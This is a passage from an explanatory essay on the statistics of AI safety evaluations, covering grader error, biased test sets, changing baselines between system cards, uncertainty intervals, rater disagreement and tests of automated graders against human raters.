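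Fiedler chose models of similar ability, so the true gaps were all small. The largest difference between a reported lead and a true one was 17.5 points, in biology. A distortion of that size could account for all of OpenAI's 14-point gain on self-harm, but not for its gains of 65 points on mental health and 47 on emotional reliance. This comparison is a rough guide at best, because assessing an explanation in biology is very different from assessing a reply to someone in crisis.

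### Why correction can make a comparison worse

Because human labels are expensive, a developer might measure error rates on one model and use them to correct both models' scores. The Rogan-Gladen correction then divides the reported gap between the models by J. If the reported gap has the wrong sign, the correction makes the error larger.

Fiedler tried this with error rates from Qwen 2.5. In biology, where Mistral Large's true lead was 4.8 points, the correction changed the estimated lead from −12.7 to −33.0, with an interval from −49.3 to −19.4. When he measured the grader's error rates separately for each model, the estimate was close to zero, but the interval ran from −64 to +53. PPI++, which also used human labels for each model, gave an estimate with the correct sign, but it was far too high at +14.9, and its interval, from 5.9 to 23.7, excluded the true lead.

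In his simulations, he set the true gap at 5 points and the grader's J on the first model at 0.3, then increased its J on the second model. When J was 0.3 on both, the uncorrected comparison was already biased because low J shrinks the measured gap. The correction that shares error rates between the models became less accurate as the difference in J grew. By the time the difference reached 0.3, this correction had a larger error than the uncorrected comparison, and fewer of its intervals contained the true gap. PPI++ with separate labels remained fairly stable.

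Fiedler recommends reporting ΔJ, the difference in J between the two models, with an interval. If the interval excludes zero, the developer shouldn't use the same error rates for both models. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that using the same rates is safe, as the mathematics comparison showed.

ΔJ also misses an important kind of differential error, in which a grader becomes more lenient but J stays the same because a rise in sensitivity offsets an equal fall in specificity. Suppose the grader's sensitivity is 0.85 on the old model and 0.95 on the new one, while its specificity falls from 0.80 to 0.70. J is 0.65 for both. If both models are actually 85% compliant, the grader reports a 10-point improvement, from about 75% for the old model to about 85% for the new one.

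Similarly, in Fiedler's engineering comparison, Mistral Large was more lenient towards Gemma 3 than towards Qwen 2.5, with a specificity of 0.64 against 0.80 and a sensitivity of 0.71 against 0.65. Its labels gave a lead of 9.3 points instead of 1.2. The interval for ΔJ included zero, but the interval for the difference in specificity did not. Developers therefore need to compare sensitivity and specificity separately across models.

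### Safety graders on different models

There is also evidence that the accuracy of safety graders varies between models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four graders on four open models' responses to harmful requests, using human labels for 6,642 responses. For one analysis, the researchers selected equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for every combination of model and attack method, so a grader that guessed at random would be right half the time.

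On responses to requests that used no special attack, one grader was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of the time for the larger Gemma model. With equal numbers of each label, J is twice the accuracy minus 1, so the grader's J was −0.10 for Llama and 0.16 for Gemma. A negative J means the grader was more likely to call a response harmful when people had labelled it harmless than when they had labelled it harmful.

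Accuracy also depended on the type of harm and on the individual request. Average accuracy rose from under 60% to 70% when the researchers kept only the 41 of the 100 requests that the graders judged most accurately.

These figures exaggerate how badly the graders would do on ordinary responses. To save money, the researchers only asked people to label responses that a separate automatic grader had flagged as harmful. This removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to recognise, and kept many harmless responses that the separate grader had wrongly flagged. The 45% accuracy therefore applies to difficult cases. It's still relevant to a developer whose newest model rarely fails in obvious ways, because the remaining cases will be difficult too.

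### What makes two rates comparable

Equal grader errors do little to support a comparison if the two percentages measure different things. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out conditions for comparing attack success rates, meaning the percentage of attempts to make a model misbehave that succeed. If an attack fails exactly when the response complies with policy, the attack success rate is 100% minus the compliance percentage on those attempts, so the same conditions apply to comparing compliance percentages.

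Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing two AI systems involves the same kind of claim as comparing two medical treatments. In their example, 65% of trial patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. The difference is a fact about those patients, but the claim that the new treatment is better also covers other patients and assumes that three-year survival is what matters. The trial's researchers use the observed percentages to estimate quantities in a larger population.

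Their first condition is conceptual coherence, which means that the underlying quantities must be comparable. Three-year survival on one treatment, for example, is not comparable with two-year survival on another. To define the quantity for an AI system, evaluators have to specify which responses count as failures, what range of requests they want to cover, and under what conditions they make those requests.

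Reports also have to specify how they combine repeated attempts. If an attack works on 1% of tries, an evaluator who tries once per request will measure a 1% success rate, while one who tries 50 times and counts any success will measure about 39%. The same model could therefore appear 99% or 61% compliant. Testing more requests would make both figures more precise, but they still wouldn't be comparable.

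The second condition is measurement validity, which means that the observed rates must accurately measure what the evaluators defined. Evaluators first define a failure, and the grader then applies that definition imperfectly. Two of the evaluators in Wan and colleagues' study ranked Llama-2 and Llama-3 in opposite orders, but they also defined harm differently, so more accurate measurement alone wouldn't necessarily have made them agree.

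A precise definition can also be irrelevant. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of counting a response as undesirable whenever it contains the word "hibiscus". A grader could apply this rule perfectly, but the results wouldn't measure safety.

The paper presents the two conditions as jointly sufficient for a meaningful comparison. Valid measurement isn't always necessary to rank two models correctly, although the paper's title implies that it is. A grader with the same error rates on both models and a J of 0.75 gives the wrong percentage for each, but still ranks them correctly. This exception has little practical use, since a developer has to measure the grader's errors on both models to know that they are equal.

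OpenAI's comparison of the August and October versions does fairly well on coherence because it used the same named test sets and the same metric for both. The comparison's validity is unknown because OpenAI published no error rates for either version.

### Test sets built from old failures

Even with a perfect grader, the choice of test conversations can exaggerate an improvement. OpenAI built its October tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases in which its existing models weren't giving ideal responses, then scored the August version on them. The tests therefore probably underrepresent any new weaknesses of the October version.

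In a hypothetical example, two models each respond to the same 10,000 conversations. On 500 of them, the old model fails 80% of the time and the new one 10%. On another 500, these rates are reversed. On the remaining 9,000, both fail 5% of the time. Each model is expected to fail on 900 conversations, so both have the same expected compliance rate, 91%.

The developer now builds a test set from the 900 conversations on which the old model failed. About 400 come from the first group, 50 from the second and 450 from the rest.

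| Conversations and responses | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 conversations | 91% | 91% |
| Test set, old model's original responses | 0% | 89% |
| Test set, new responses from both models | 61% | 89% |

In the second row, the old model scores zero by construction. Generating new responses raises its score to 61% without any change to the model, because many of its failures were due to chance and seldom repeat. This is called regression to the mean. A developer can avoid that part of the problem by running the old model again, as OpenAI seems to have done when it scored the August version retrospectively.

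The third row still shows a 28-point improvement, although the new model is no better across all conversations. It is better on the first group but worse on the second, which is almost absent from the test set. If the developer had collected the new model's failures instead, the old model would appear 28 points better.

OpenAI warned that error rates on its tests don't represent average production traffic. So neither the August version's 27% compliance rate nor the size of the improvement is representative of that traffic.

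The other results in the same document suggest that selection may have mattered. Across the 11 older categories of harmful text, scores changed by between −0.8 and +12.5 points, with a median gain of 5.3. Scores on the two new sets rose by 65 and 47 points. OpenAI says it made the older sets difficult in the same way, but it built them before the August version launched, so that version had less of a disadvantage on them.

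Another explanation for the contrast is that OpenAI designed the October update to improve mental-health conversations and emotional reliance, so we would expect larger gains there than in categories such as hate speech. Self-harm is a better comparison because the update also targeted it, but OpenAI tested it on older sets. Failures fell by less than half on both self-harm sets, compared with about 90% or more on the two new sets.

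Even this comparison isn't conclusive, because OpenAI had worked on self-harm for longer and may already have fixed the easiest problems by August. I think the new sets show a real improvement on the failures OpenAI was trying to fix, but probably exaggerate the improvement on sensitive conversations in general. To measure the general improvement, OpenAI could choose conversations without looking at either version's responses, or include equal numbers of known failures from each.

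### New graders and rescored models

Developers also change their tests between reports. Anthropic's February *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that the model responded appropriately in 82% (±11 points) of long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. In Anthropic's April system card for a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 scored 64% (±14 points) and Mythos Preview scored 94% (±7 points).

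Anthropic had in the meantime replaced the single grader for these conversations with separate graders for suicide and self-harm, partly to catch the delayed referrals and discouraging language that its experts had noticed in Sonnet 4.6. The lower score for Opus 4.6 probably reflects these stricter criteria rather than any change in the model.

Other causes are possible, because the card doesn't say whether Anthropic graded the old conversations again or generated new ones. The conversations vary each time Anthropic runs its tests, because a Claude model plays the user from an expert's description of the scenario, with details such as the user's personality and tone chosen at random. If Anthropic generated new conversations and the margins are 95% intervals, chance alone would produce a difference of 18 points or more about one time in 20.

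The size of the improvement depends heavily on the baseline. Taking each model's score from its own card gives a rise from 82% to 94%, or 12 points. The April card, which applies the new graders to both models, shows a rise from 64% to 94%, or 30 points. The second comparison is better because it uses one standard for both models. Anthropic notes that results for earlier models differ from previous cards because it updated the evaluations, and it describes the long-conversation tests as comparisons at a given point in time rather than fixed benchmarks.

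In another test, the choice of baseline reverses the conclusion. Anthropic measures how often its models refuse malicious requests in Claude Code, its programming tool. In February, it reported that Opus 4.6 refused 99.6% of them with the product's safeguards in place. Anthropic then added 12 harder cases to the original 49. In the April system card, Opus 4.6 refused 83.3% and Mythos Preview 96.7%. Comparing Mythos Preview's result with the February figure would suggest that refusals had become slightly less common, while the April figures show a clear improvement over Opus 4.6.

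Most of the drop for Opus 4.6 seems to come from the new cases. If it did as well as before on the original 49, it refused only about a sixth of the attempts on the 12 new ones. Anthropic says earlier models didn't consistently refuse the new requests to create ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

Adding new requests to a test can also make the newer model look worse. Anthropic added a category on illegal and controlled substances to a test of single harmful requests. Mythos Preview failed on more than 25% of the requests in that category, compared with under 5% for Opus 4.6, and its overall score was 1.4 points lower. Anthropic attributes almost all of that difference to the new category. On a harder test without that category, the two models scored 99.1% and 99.2%.

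Rescoring the older model gives both models the same test, but the graders may still make more errors on one than on the other. Anthropic's new graders for suicide and self-harm check for faults that its experts found in the previous generation of models. OpenAI similarly built its new test sets from cases that its existing models handled badly. Anthropic had also said that it planned to explore addressing those faults through training. Mythos Preview may well be better in these conversations, but if it has developed new faults, graders built around the old ones could miss them. To check for new faults, experts would have to read its conversations as closely as they read those of Sonnet 4.6.

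## What an uncertainty interval covers and what it leaves out

Anthropic prints 95% confidence intervals beside its scores. If evaluators repeated the whole measurement many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. An interval's meaning therefore depends on what changes between repetitions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from an unlimited population of similar questions, so each repetition would use a new set.

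Suppose a grader labels exactly 910 of 1,000 conversations compliant, in line with OpenAI's 91% for self-harm. The usual interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, calculated from the observed score. The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson proposed in 1927, instead includes every true rate θ that could easily have produced the observed score *p*:

|*p* − θ| ≤ 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/*n*).

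With *p* = 0.91 and *n* = 1,000, Wilson's interval runs from 89.1% to 92.6%. The usual method gives nearly the same range here, but the two differ greatly on small test sets. If a model passes all 15 conversations in a set, the usual interval runs from 100% to 100%, while Wilson's runs from 80% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual interval often dramatically understates the uncertainty on tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

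OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases for its test set and later described them as closer to a "worst case", so the range from 89.1% to 92.6% applies only to other conversations chosen in the same way. Even that assumes the test conversations are representative, because nobody drew them at random. Fiedler similarly states that his intervals extend to other exam questions only if the ones he used are representative.

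### What else could change in a repetition

A new set of conversations is only one of the things that could differ if a developer repeated the measurement.

| What changes | How to estimate its effect | Do more test conversations reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Test conversations | Wilson interval, or clustered errors if conversations are related | Yes, if the new ones are independent |
| The model's responses | Several responses per conversation | Yes |
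| The grader's run-to-run variation | Grading the same responses repeatedly | Yes |
| Calibration sample | Adding its variance to that of the test set | No |
| Raters | A bootstrap over raters and responses | No |
| Rubric | Rescoring under other reasonable rubrics | No |

If the model answers each conversation once and the grader labels each answer once, the Wilson interval already covers the first three rows. Each label varies randomly with the conversation, the response and the grading run, and this variation averages out over 1,000 independent conversations. The interval omits the last three rows, and it also omits any mistake the grader makes consistently, because a new run would repeat that mistake.

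Test items often come in groups, such as several conversations written from one scenario or several messages from one conversation. Items in a group tend to pass or fail together, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated items. Clustered standard errors account for this by including how much scores in the same group deviate from the average together. In results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that clustering made the standard error 1.1 times as large on one reading test and three times as large on another, which had 9,622 questions about 588 passages.

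Suppose a developer labels 1,000 messages, 20 from each of 50 conversations, and 91% comply. If labels within a conversation have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the compliance estimate is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7 times as large as for independent messages, and the 95% margin of error grows from 1.8 points to 4.6. Labelling unlimited messages from the same 50 conversations would reduce the margin only to 4.3 points, so the developer needs more conversations to reduce it further.

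**The model's responses.** Let *x* be the chance that the model responds acceptably to a given conversation. With *K* responses to each of *n* conversations, Miller's formula for the variance of the score is

[variance of *x* + average of *x*(1 − *x*)/*K*] / *n*.

The variance of *x* comes from the choice of conversations, and the second term comes from the randomness of the responses. A model could score 91% by always passing 91% of the conversations and always failing the rest. Extra responses to each conversation would then leave the margin at 1.8 points. If the model instead had a 91% chance of passing every conversation, four responses to each would halve the margin to 0.9 points. A developer making a claim about only these 1,000 conversations needs just the second term, because the conversations would be the same in every repetition.

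Evaluators can't treat four responses to each of 1,000 conversations as 4,000 independent results. If the four responses to each conversation always all pass or all fail, this mistake makes the interval half as wide as it should be. Miller recommends averaging the scores within each conversation, then calculating the standard error across those averages.

He also advises against making the model less random just to get steadier scores. Developers can do this by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. Suppose a model gives a good reply to some conversation 70% of the time at its normal temperature, but always gives the same good reply at temperature zero. Testing it at temperature zero raises its score on that conversation to 100%, but users at the normal temperature still get a bad reply 30% of the time.

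*Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists hardware and the evaluation procedure among the causes of run-to-run variation. Grading the same responses repeatedly, as the VERA-MH researchers did, measures how much the grader's labels vary, but only a comparison with human labels would show whether the grader is consistently too lenient.

Those human labels add error from the calibration sample. Lee and colleagues point out that this error determines the width of the interval once the test set is very large. In the earlier example with 200 calibration labels, unlimited test conversations would reduce the margin only from 4.9 points to 4.3.

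When people supply the labels, a different panel might have been stricter. Suppose three clinicians each label all 1,000 responses, and the pass rates given by clinicians like them have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. That spread is small compared with the disagreement about boundaries among the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study. The choice of clinicians alone contributes a standard error of 8/√3, or 4.6 points. The full margin of error is about 9 points with either 1,000 or 10,000 conversations. With 12 clinicians and 1,000 conversations, it would be just under 5 points.

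Researchers can estimate an uncertainty interval with a bootstrap. A computer draws raters and responses with replacement from those in the study, recalculates the score, and repeats this thousands of times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The method works poorly with very few raters. With three, it understates the variance due to raters by a third on average, and one draw in nine consists of the same rater three times.

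The simulation has to keep each rater's labels together. If it picks new raters separately for every response, a strict rater's influence averages out, which wouldn't happen in a real study. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) compares the two approaches and finds that following raters across items gives higher p-values, meaning weaker evidence that two models differ. Giving separate batches of items to separate groups of raters adds variation, because each batch reflects its own group's habits.

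No one draws rubrics at random from a population, so a 95% interval for the choice of rubric would have no clear meaning. A developer can instead rescore the same responses under other reasonable rubrics, or other readings of one rubric, and publish the range. Figures ranged from 52% to 65% across the three graders in Zhang and colleagues' study, while the sampling margin on each figure is less than 1.5 points. Chouldechova and colleagues note more generally that intervals deal with reliability, or how much a result varies by chance. The researchers' own main concern is validity, or whether the result measures the right thing.

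### Intervals for a difference between two models

Suppose an old model passes 91% of 1,000 conversations and a new model passes 93% of the same conversations. The Wilson intervals, 89.1% to 92.6% and 91.2% to 94.4%, overlap, so a reader might conclude that the improvement could easily be chance.

That conclusion ignores the fact that both models faced the same conversations. A difficult set lowers both scores, so much of the luck in choosing conversations cancels out of the difference. A paired interval uses the change on each conversation. Let *b* be the share of conversations that only the new model passes and *c* the share that only the old one passes. The interval is

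(*b* − *c*) ± 1.96 × √[(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²)/*n*].

If the new model passes 30 conversations that the old one failed, and fails 10 that the old one passed, the gain is 2 points, with a paired interval from 0.8 to 3.2. Treating the two scores as independent would widen the interval to between −0.4 and 4.4. Only the paired interval excludes zero, though both come from the same test results.

Readers can't calculate a paired interval from two models' separate scores, so Miller asks developers to publish the difference, its standard error and the correlation between the models' scores. He also gives a formula for how many questions a test needs. Under his example assumptions, a developer needs 969 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference.

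OpenAI doesn't say how many conversations changed from fail to pass between the August and October versions of GPT-5, but the two self-harm scores limit how many could have. If both versions answered the same 1,000 conversations, the October version failed between 0 and 90 that the August version had passed. The margin on the 14-point gain is then between 2.2 and 3.4 points. If the conversations are reasonably independent of one another, a gain of that size can't be explained by chance in which conversations were chosen. But using the same conversations for both versions doesn't correct for a grader that makes different errors on each.

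Pairing also helps when raters differ in strictness. Suppose three clinicians pass 70%, 77% and 84% of an old model's responses and 85%, 91% and 97% of a new model's. Their pass rates for the new model differ by up to 12 points, but their estimates of the gain are 15, 14 and 13 points. If different clinicians had rated the two models, a reader couldn't separate the gain from the difference between the panels.

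### Why OpenAI's clinician result has no interval

OpenAI's clinicians found a 39% fall in undesired mental-health responses since GPT-4o (*n* = 677). We can't work out an uncertainty interval for that figure because the interval's width depends on facts that OpenAI didn't publish.

The width of the interval depends most on the rate of undesired responses. Suppose each model produced half of the 677 responses, every response came from a different conversation, and one clinician rated each response. If 80% of GPT-4o's responses were undesired, the standard formula for a ratio of two rates gives an interval of 31% to 46% for the reduction. If only 20% were undesired, the interval is 13% to 57%. A rate much below 20% is unlikely, given how often the clinicians disagreed.

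The interval also depends on how the responses were split between models. The reviewers compared the October version with "previous models", in the plural, so GPT-4o may have supplied well under half of the responses. If GPT-4o supplied 100 of the 677 and the October version supplied the rest, the interval at a 20% rate widens to 4–61%.

OpenAI also doesn't say whether the models answered the same conversations. If they did, the interval would probably be narrower. It doesn't say how many clinicians rated the responses or how many each one labelled, either. Some responses must have had at least two ratings, because OpenAI calculated agreement. If a few clinicians supplied most of the labels, an interval that accounted for the choice of clinicians could be much wider than any of these.

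### Bounds for disputed labels

An interval that accounts for the choice of raters still describes an average, which can hide that raters disagree on principle. When raters dispute labels, a developer can instead report bounds, which are the lowest and highest compliance rates that their labels allow.

Suppose two clinicians label 1,000 responses from each of two models, and they agree 74% of the time on both.

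| | Old model | New model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both clinicians pass the response | 52% | 66% | +14 points |
| They split | 26% | 26% | none |
| Both fail it | 22% | 8% | −14 points |
| Compliance if both must pass it | 52% | 66% | +14 points |
| Compliance if one pass is enough | 78% | 92% | +14 points |

The new model's compliance rate is between 66% and 92%, depending on how the developer resolves the splits, and the old model's is between 52% and 78%. The width of each range comes from the choice of standard, not chance, so nothing in the data makes the middle of either range more likely than the ends.

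Both ends of this gap are estimates, so a range that accounts for their uncertainty is slightly wider than the gap itself. With a Wilson interval at each end, the new model's range is 56% to 96% for 100 responses and 63% to 94% for 1,000. Labeling more responses won't make it narrower than 66% to 92% unless the clinicians start to agree more.

The two models' ranges overlap between 66% and 78%, but the new model is 14 points better under both the strict and the lenient rule. The improvement disappears only if a reader applies the lenient rule to the old model (78%) and the strict rule to the new one (66%), which makes the new model look 12 points worse. Swapping the rules makes it look 40 points better.

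The argument therefore fails if the labelling standard changes between models. This could happen if a developer hires a new panel or rewrites the rubric between the two rounds of labelling, or if clinicians can see which model wrote each response and judge the new one more leniently.

The standard can also shift less noticeably when clinicians fail responses for different reasons. Suppose first that one clinician is stricter and fails every response that the other fails. The strict clinician passes 52% of the old model's responses and 66% of the new model's, the lenient one passes 78% and 92%, and each finds a 14-point gain. Now suppose instead that one clinician fails responses that lack urgency, and the other fails responses that don't mention being an AI. If all the disputed responses from the old model lacked the AI reminder and all those from the new model lacked urgency, the clinician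 who cares about urgency would pass 78% of the old model's responses and 66% of the new model's. The other would pass 52% and 92%. The average gain is still 14 points and both clinicians applied a constant standard, but they disagree about which model is better. A developer should therefore publish each rater's gain alongside the bounds.

Bounds have two other weaknesses. First, they count every split as a real disagreement, so raters' careless mistakes make them wider than necessary. Asking both raters to recheck the responses they split on would remove some of these mistakes. Second, bounds widen as the panel grows. If each clinician independently has an 80% chance of passing any response, two clinicians will both pass 64% of responses and at least one will pass 96%. With five clinicians, all five will pass 33% and at least one will pass almost 100%. Bounds for two models are therefore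 comparable only if the same number of people rated every response.

### More responses or more raters

Since clinicians' time is limited, a developer must choose between labelling many responses once and labelling fewer responses several times. Many test builders collect several labels per item and keep the majority label. Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that this wastes labels when the goal is to find the more accurate of two classifiers. Given a large enough budget, it is best to label as many items as possible, once each.

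A grader is a classifier, so the result applies directly to a choice between two graders. Suppose, as before, that each clinician is right 85% of the time. Measured against single labels, the better grader's expected lead shrinks to 2 × 0.85 − 1, or 70% of its true size. A majority of three clinicians is right about 94% of the time, so the lead shrinks only to 88%, or 1.25 times its size with single labels. But with the same total number of labels, collecting three per response means testing a third as many responses, which increases the chance variation in the lead by a factor of about √3, or 1.73. This outweighs the increase in the lead, which is at most a factor of 1.5 even with raters barely better than chance.

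The formal proof covers only large budgets. For small ones, Dorner and Hardt checked nearly five billion combinations of settings by computer, and one label per item always did best. Their result assumes that raters are right more often than not and that their mistakes don't favour the worse classifier. They name several exceptions, including when the developer needs a precise accuracy figure rather than a ranking and when items are expensive. By the rough calculation above, three labels per item are better once a test conversation costs more than about two and a half times as much to produce as a label. Conversations that specialists write and review could well cost more than that.

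Comparing two models' compliance is slightly different because the clinicians label each model's responses separately. If the responses come from separate samples of conversations and clinicians are right 85% of the time, single labels are still the better choice, by the same kind of calculation, until true compliance reaches about 98%. Above that, most "undesirable" labels are mistakes, and a majority vote removes enough of them to justify the extra labelling.

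*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), a study of how people rate machine translation, supports the case for more items. It examines how often two repetitions of a study would rank the same systems in the same order. Rankings were consistently more stable when studies collected one rating per document than when they collected two ratings on half as many documents.

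*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) seems to contradict this. In simulations based on seven real datasets, it found that, for a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 responses per item could make a comparison between two models more reproducible than collecting fewer responses on more items. The follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, shows that the best number of raters per item also depends on how the simulation treats raters. For DICES, a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety, the best number rose from 40 to 100 when the simulation followed each rater across items. For a dataset on toxic language, it rose from 9 to 20 when separate groups of raters handled separate batches.

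Much of the conflict arises because the studies measure different things. Dorner and Hardt assume that the right label is the one most raters would choose. The later work also uses measures such as mean absolute error, which can compare a model's prediction with the average of people's ratings on each item. Suppose 60% of clinicians would pass a response, and one grader predicts 60% while another predicts 100%. Measured against a single clinician's label, the accurate grader's average error is 0.48 and the other's is 0.40, so the worse grader looks better. Averaging the labels of 100 clinicians reduces the accurate grader's error to about 0.04, while the other's stays at about 0.40.

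The table shows three ways to spend 1,800 labels, about the number of responses in OpenAI's clinician study.

| Allocation | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| 1,800 responses, one label each | Which model's responses clinicians pass more often | How often clinicians would disagree |
| 900 responses, two labels each | How many labels are disputed, and the resulting bounds | How clinicians as a group divide on a given response |
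| 18 responses, 100 labels each | What share of clinicians would pass each response | A dependable compliance rate for either model |

The number of labels per response and the number of raters are separate choices. A developer can label each response once and still use 50 clinicians, each of whom labels a different 36 of the 1,800 responses. With the earlier standard deviation of 8 points between clinicians, the choice of panel would contribute a standard error of about 1.1 points, compared with 4.6 for a panel of three. However, all 50 clinicians would need training.

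Dorner and Hardt recommend first collecting several labels per item on a small sample, to find out where raters disagree and improve the instructions, and then collecting one label per item for the main test. With 1,800 labels, a developer could have clinicians label 1,500 responses once and another 150 twice. If the two labels differed on 26% of the 150, the margin of error on that figure would be about 7 percentage points. Readers could then tell whether clinicians disagree on about a quarter of the responses or only a few.

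## Human baselines and how a grader is checked against them

Developers often report a human baseline beside a grader's results for comparison. This baseline can be any of three measurements.

| Baseline | How a developer measures it | What it tells the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Rater agreement | Several people label the same responses | How much a label depends on who gives it |
| Grader agreement | The grader and people label the same responses | Whether the grader can replace a person |
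| Expert score | Experts write their own responses and the grader labels them | What percentage a competent person would get |

Clinicians rating the responses often disagreed, and the 71-77% in OpenAI's October announcement is the rate at which they agreed with each other. The announcement doesn't give the other two baselines, so readers can't tell whether the grader agreed with any of the clinicians or how a psychiatrist's own replies would have scored.

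The expert score helps readers judge whether the model's 92% is good. If clinicians' replies scored 99%, the model would fail eight times as often as clinicians. If their replies scored 80%, the model might be better than clinicians, or the rubric might reward things that clinicians have good reason not to do.

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested whether models follow their developers' published rules and found a rule of this kind. A user wrote that a friend lay unconscious beside a pool and asked for the steps of CPR. Three models gave the steps, and all three graders marked every reply as a failure, because OpenAI's Model Spec required the model to offer only generic advice with a disclaimer. A paramedic's reply would probably have failed too. Ahmed and colleagues blame both the wording of the rule and the graders' literal reading of it.

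A rule that suits a chatbot can also be wrong for a clinician. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Zeneli and colleagues, 2026) treats challenging or questioning a user's delusion as a fault, but it also cites guidelines that encourage clinicians to help patients re-evaluate their beliefs. A psychiatrist who followed those guidelines could score lower than a chatbot that changed the subject.

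### Scoring the grader and a person against the same labels

Developers usually check a grader against the majority label of several raters, then compare the result with how often individual raters agree with each other. This comparison favours the grader, because a majority label contains fewer mistakes than one person's label and is easier for a competent grader to match.

Suppose three clinicians and a grader are all equally good. Each gives the true label 85% of the time, and their errors are independent.

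| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One clinician with another | 74.5% |
| The grader with one clinician | 74.5% |
| The grader with the majority of the three clinicians | 81% |
| One clinician with the majority of the three, including that clinician | 87% |

If a developer reported 81% for the grader beside 74.5% for the clinicians, the grader would seem better than the clinicians. Even a grader that was right only 78% of the time would match the majority label on 74.5% of responses and seem as good as a clinician. The last row has the opposite bias, in the clinicians' favor, because each clinician's own vote helps decide the majority.

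The VERA-MH researchers report agreement of 0.81 between the grader and the clinicians' consensus, and 0.77 among individual clinicians. These are different kinds of comparison, so the grader's higher figure may come from that difference rather than from better judgement.

A fairer method is to hold out each rater in turn and score both that rater and the grader against the remaining raters. In the example above, the clinicians and the grader would both score 74.5%.

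*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in language models, used a simple version of this comparison. Six people labelled whether responses broke a given rule, with two people on each of 90 items. The grader agreed with individual raters 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and the raters agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). With only 90 pairs of human labels, the margin of error on the agreement between raters is about 6.5 points, so the results can't show whether the grader or the human raters are better.

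A grader can also agree with human raters more often than they agree with one another. In the example, a perfect grader would agree with each clinician 85% of the time, while any two clinicians would agree with each other 74.5% of the time. A grader that exceeds the agreement among raters may be more accurate than they are, or it may share a bias that most of them have.

### The alternative annotator test

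*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the held-out comparison into a statistical test that needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 labelled items.

For each item, the researcher holds out one rater, *j*, and counts how many of the remaining raters gave the same label as the grader and how many gave the same label as *j*. Let ρ_grader be the share of items on which the grader matches at least as many of them as *j* does, and let ρ_*j* be the share on which *j* matches at least as many as the grader. Ties count for both. The grader beats rater *j* if the data show, with statistical significance, that

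ρ_grader > ρ_*j* − ε,

where ε is an allowance for the grader's lower cost. The grader passes if it beats at least half of the raters, after a correction for running several tests at once.

In the invented exchange about the tablets in the bin, one clinician passed the reply and two failed it. If the researcher holds out the clinician who passed it, the other two both say "non-compliant". A grader that fails the reply then does better than the held-out clinician, and a grader that passes it ties. If the researcher holds out one of the clinicians who failed it, the remaining two are split, so any label matches one of them and the grader ties with the held-out clinician.

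Calderon and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets. In one, LGBTeen, four experts had judged the emotional support that language models gave to queer teenagers. GPT-4o matched the majority label only 63% of the time, but pairs of experts agreed on only 69% of items. It beat three of the four experts and passed. Results varied across the ten aspects of the responses. Every model did well on sensitivity, but on four aspects none passed. Calderon and colleagues note that the models often struggled where the task needed emotional intelligence or an understanding of context.

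GPT-4o's pass also depended on ε. Calderon and colleagues set ε to 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers, because experts cost more. With ε at 0.1, the best model on LGBTeen failed no matter how many items they used.

An allowance of 0.2 is very generous for a safety grader. Suppose again that each of three clinicians is right 85% of the time, but the grader is right only 65% of the time. The held-out clinician does better on 22% of responses, the grader does better on 8%, and they tie on the rest. This 14-point gap is within the allowance, so with 1,000 labelled responses the grader would usually pass. Passing shows that, by this measure, a grader isn't worse than the raters by more than the allowance, which the researcher chooses.

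The basic test is also unreliable when most labels are the same. If 80% of responses are truly compliant, a program that labels every response compliant is right 80% of the time, and its gap with the clinicians is only 3.5 points. It would pass the test even at the stricter allowance, despite finding no failures. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for imbalanced labels, which a developer testing a mostly compliant model would need.

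*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) handles this problem better. It repeatedly draws a panel of human labels for each item, replaces one label with the grader's, and checks whether Krippendorff's alpha falls. By default, the test allows chance-corrected disagreement (1 minus alpha) to rise by at most 10%. For panels of three of the same clinicians, alpha would be about 0.38, and replacing one clinician with the always-pass program would lower it to about 0.11. Disagreement would rise by 44%, so the program would fail the test.

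This version doesn't need the same people to label every item, so it suits studies where many clinicians each label a few responses. In tests of 18 language models on 20 datasets, 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35%) passed. The figure rose to 47% when Omar and colleagues used the best prompt for each combination. Whether a model passed depended mainly on the task, so a grader that passed on one kind of judgement would need to be tested again on another.

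Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, since a grader can't preserve a shared standard that people don't have. The three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study had a pooled alpha of 0.147. A developer using ratings like theirs would first have to decide whose standard the grader should follow. Omar and colleagues also warn that a grader can pass while disagreeing with a minority of raters, and suggest running the test separately for each group.

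### The physician check in HealthBench

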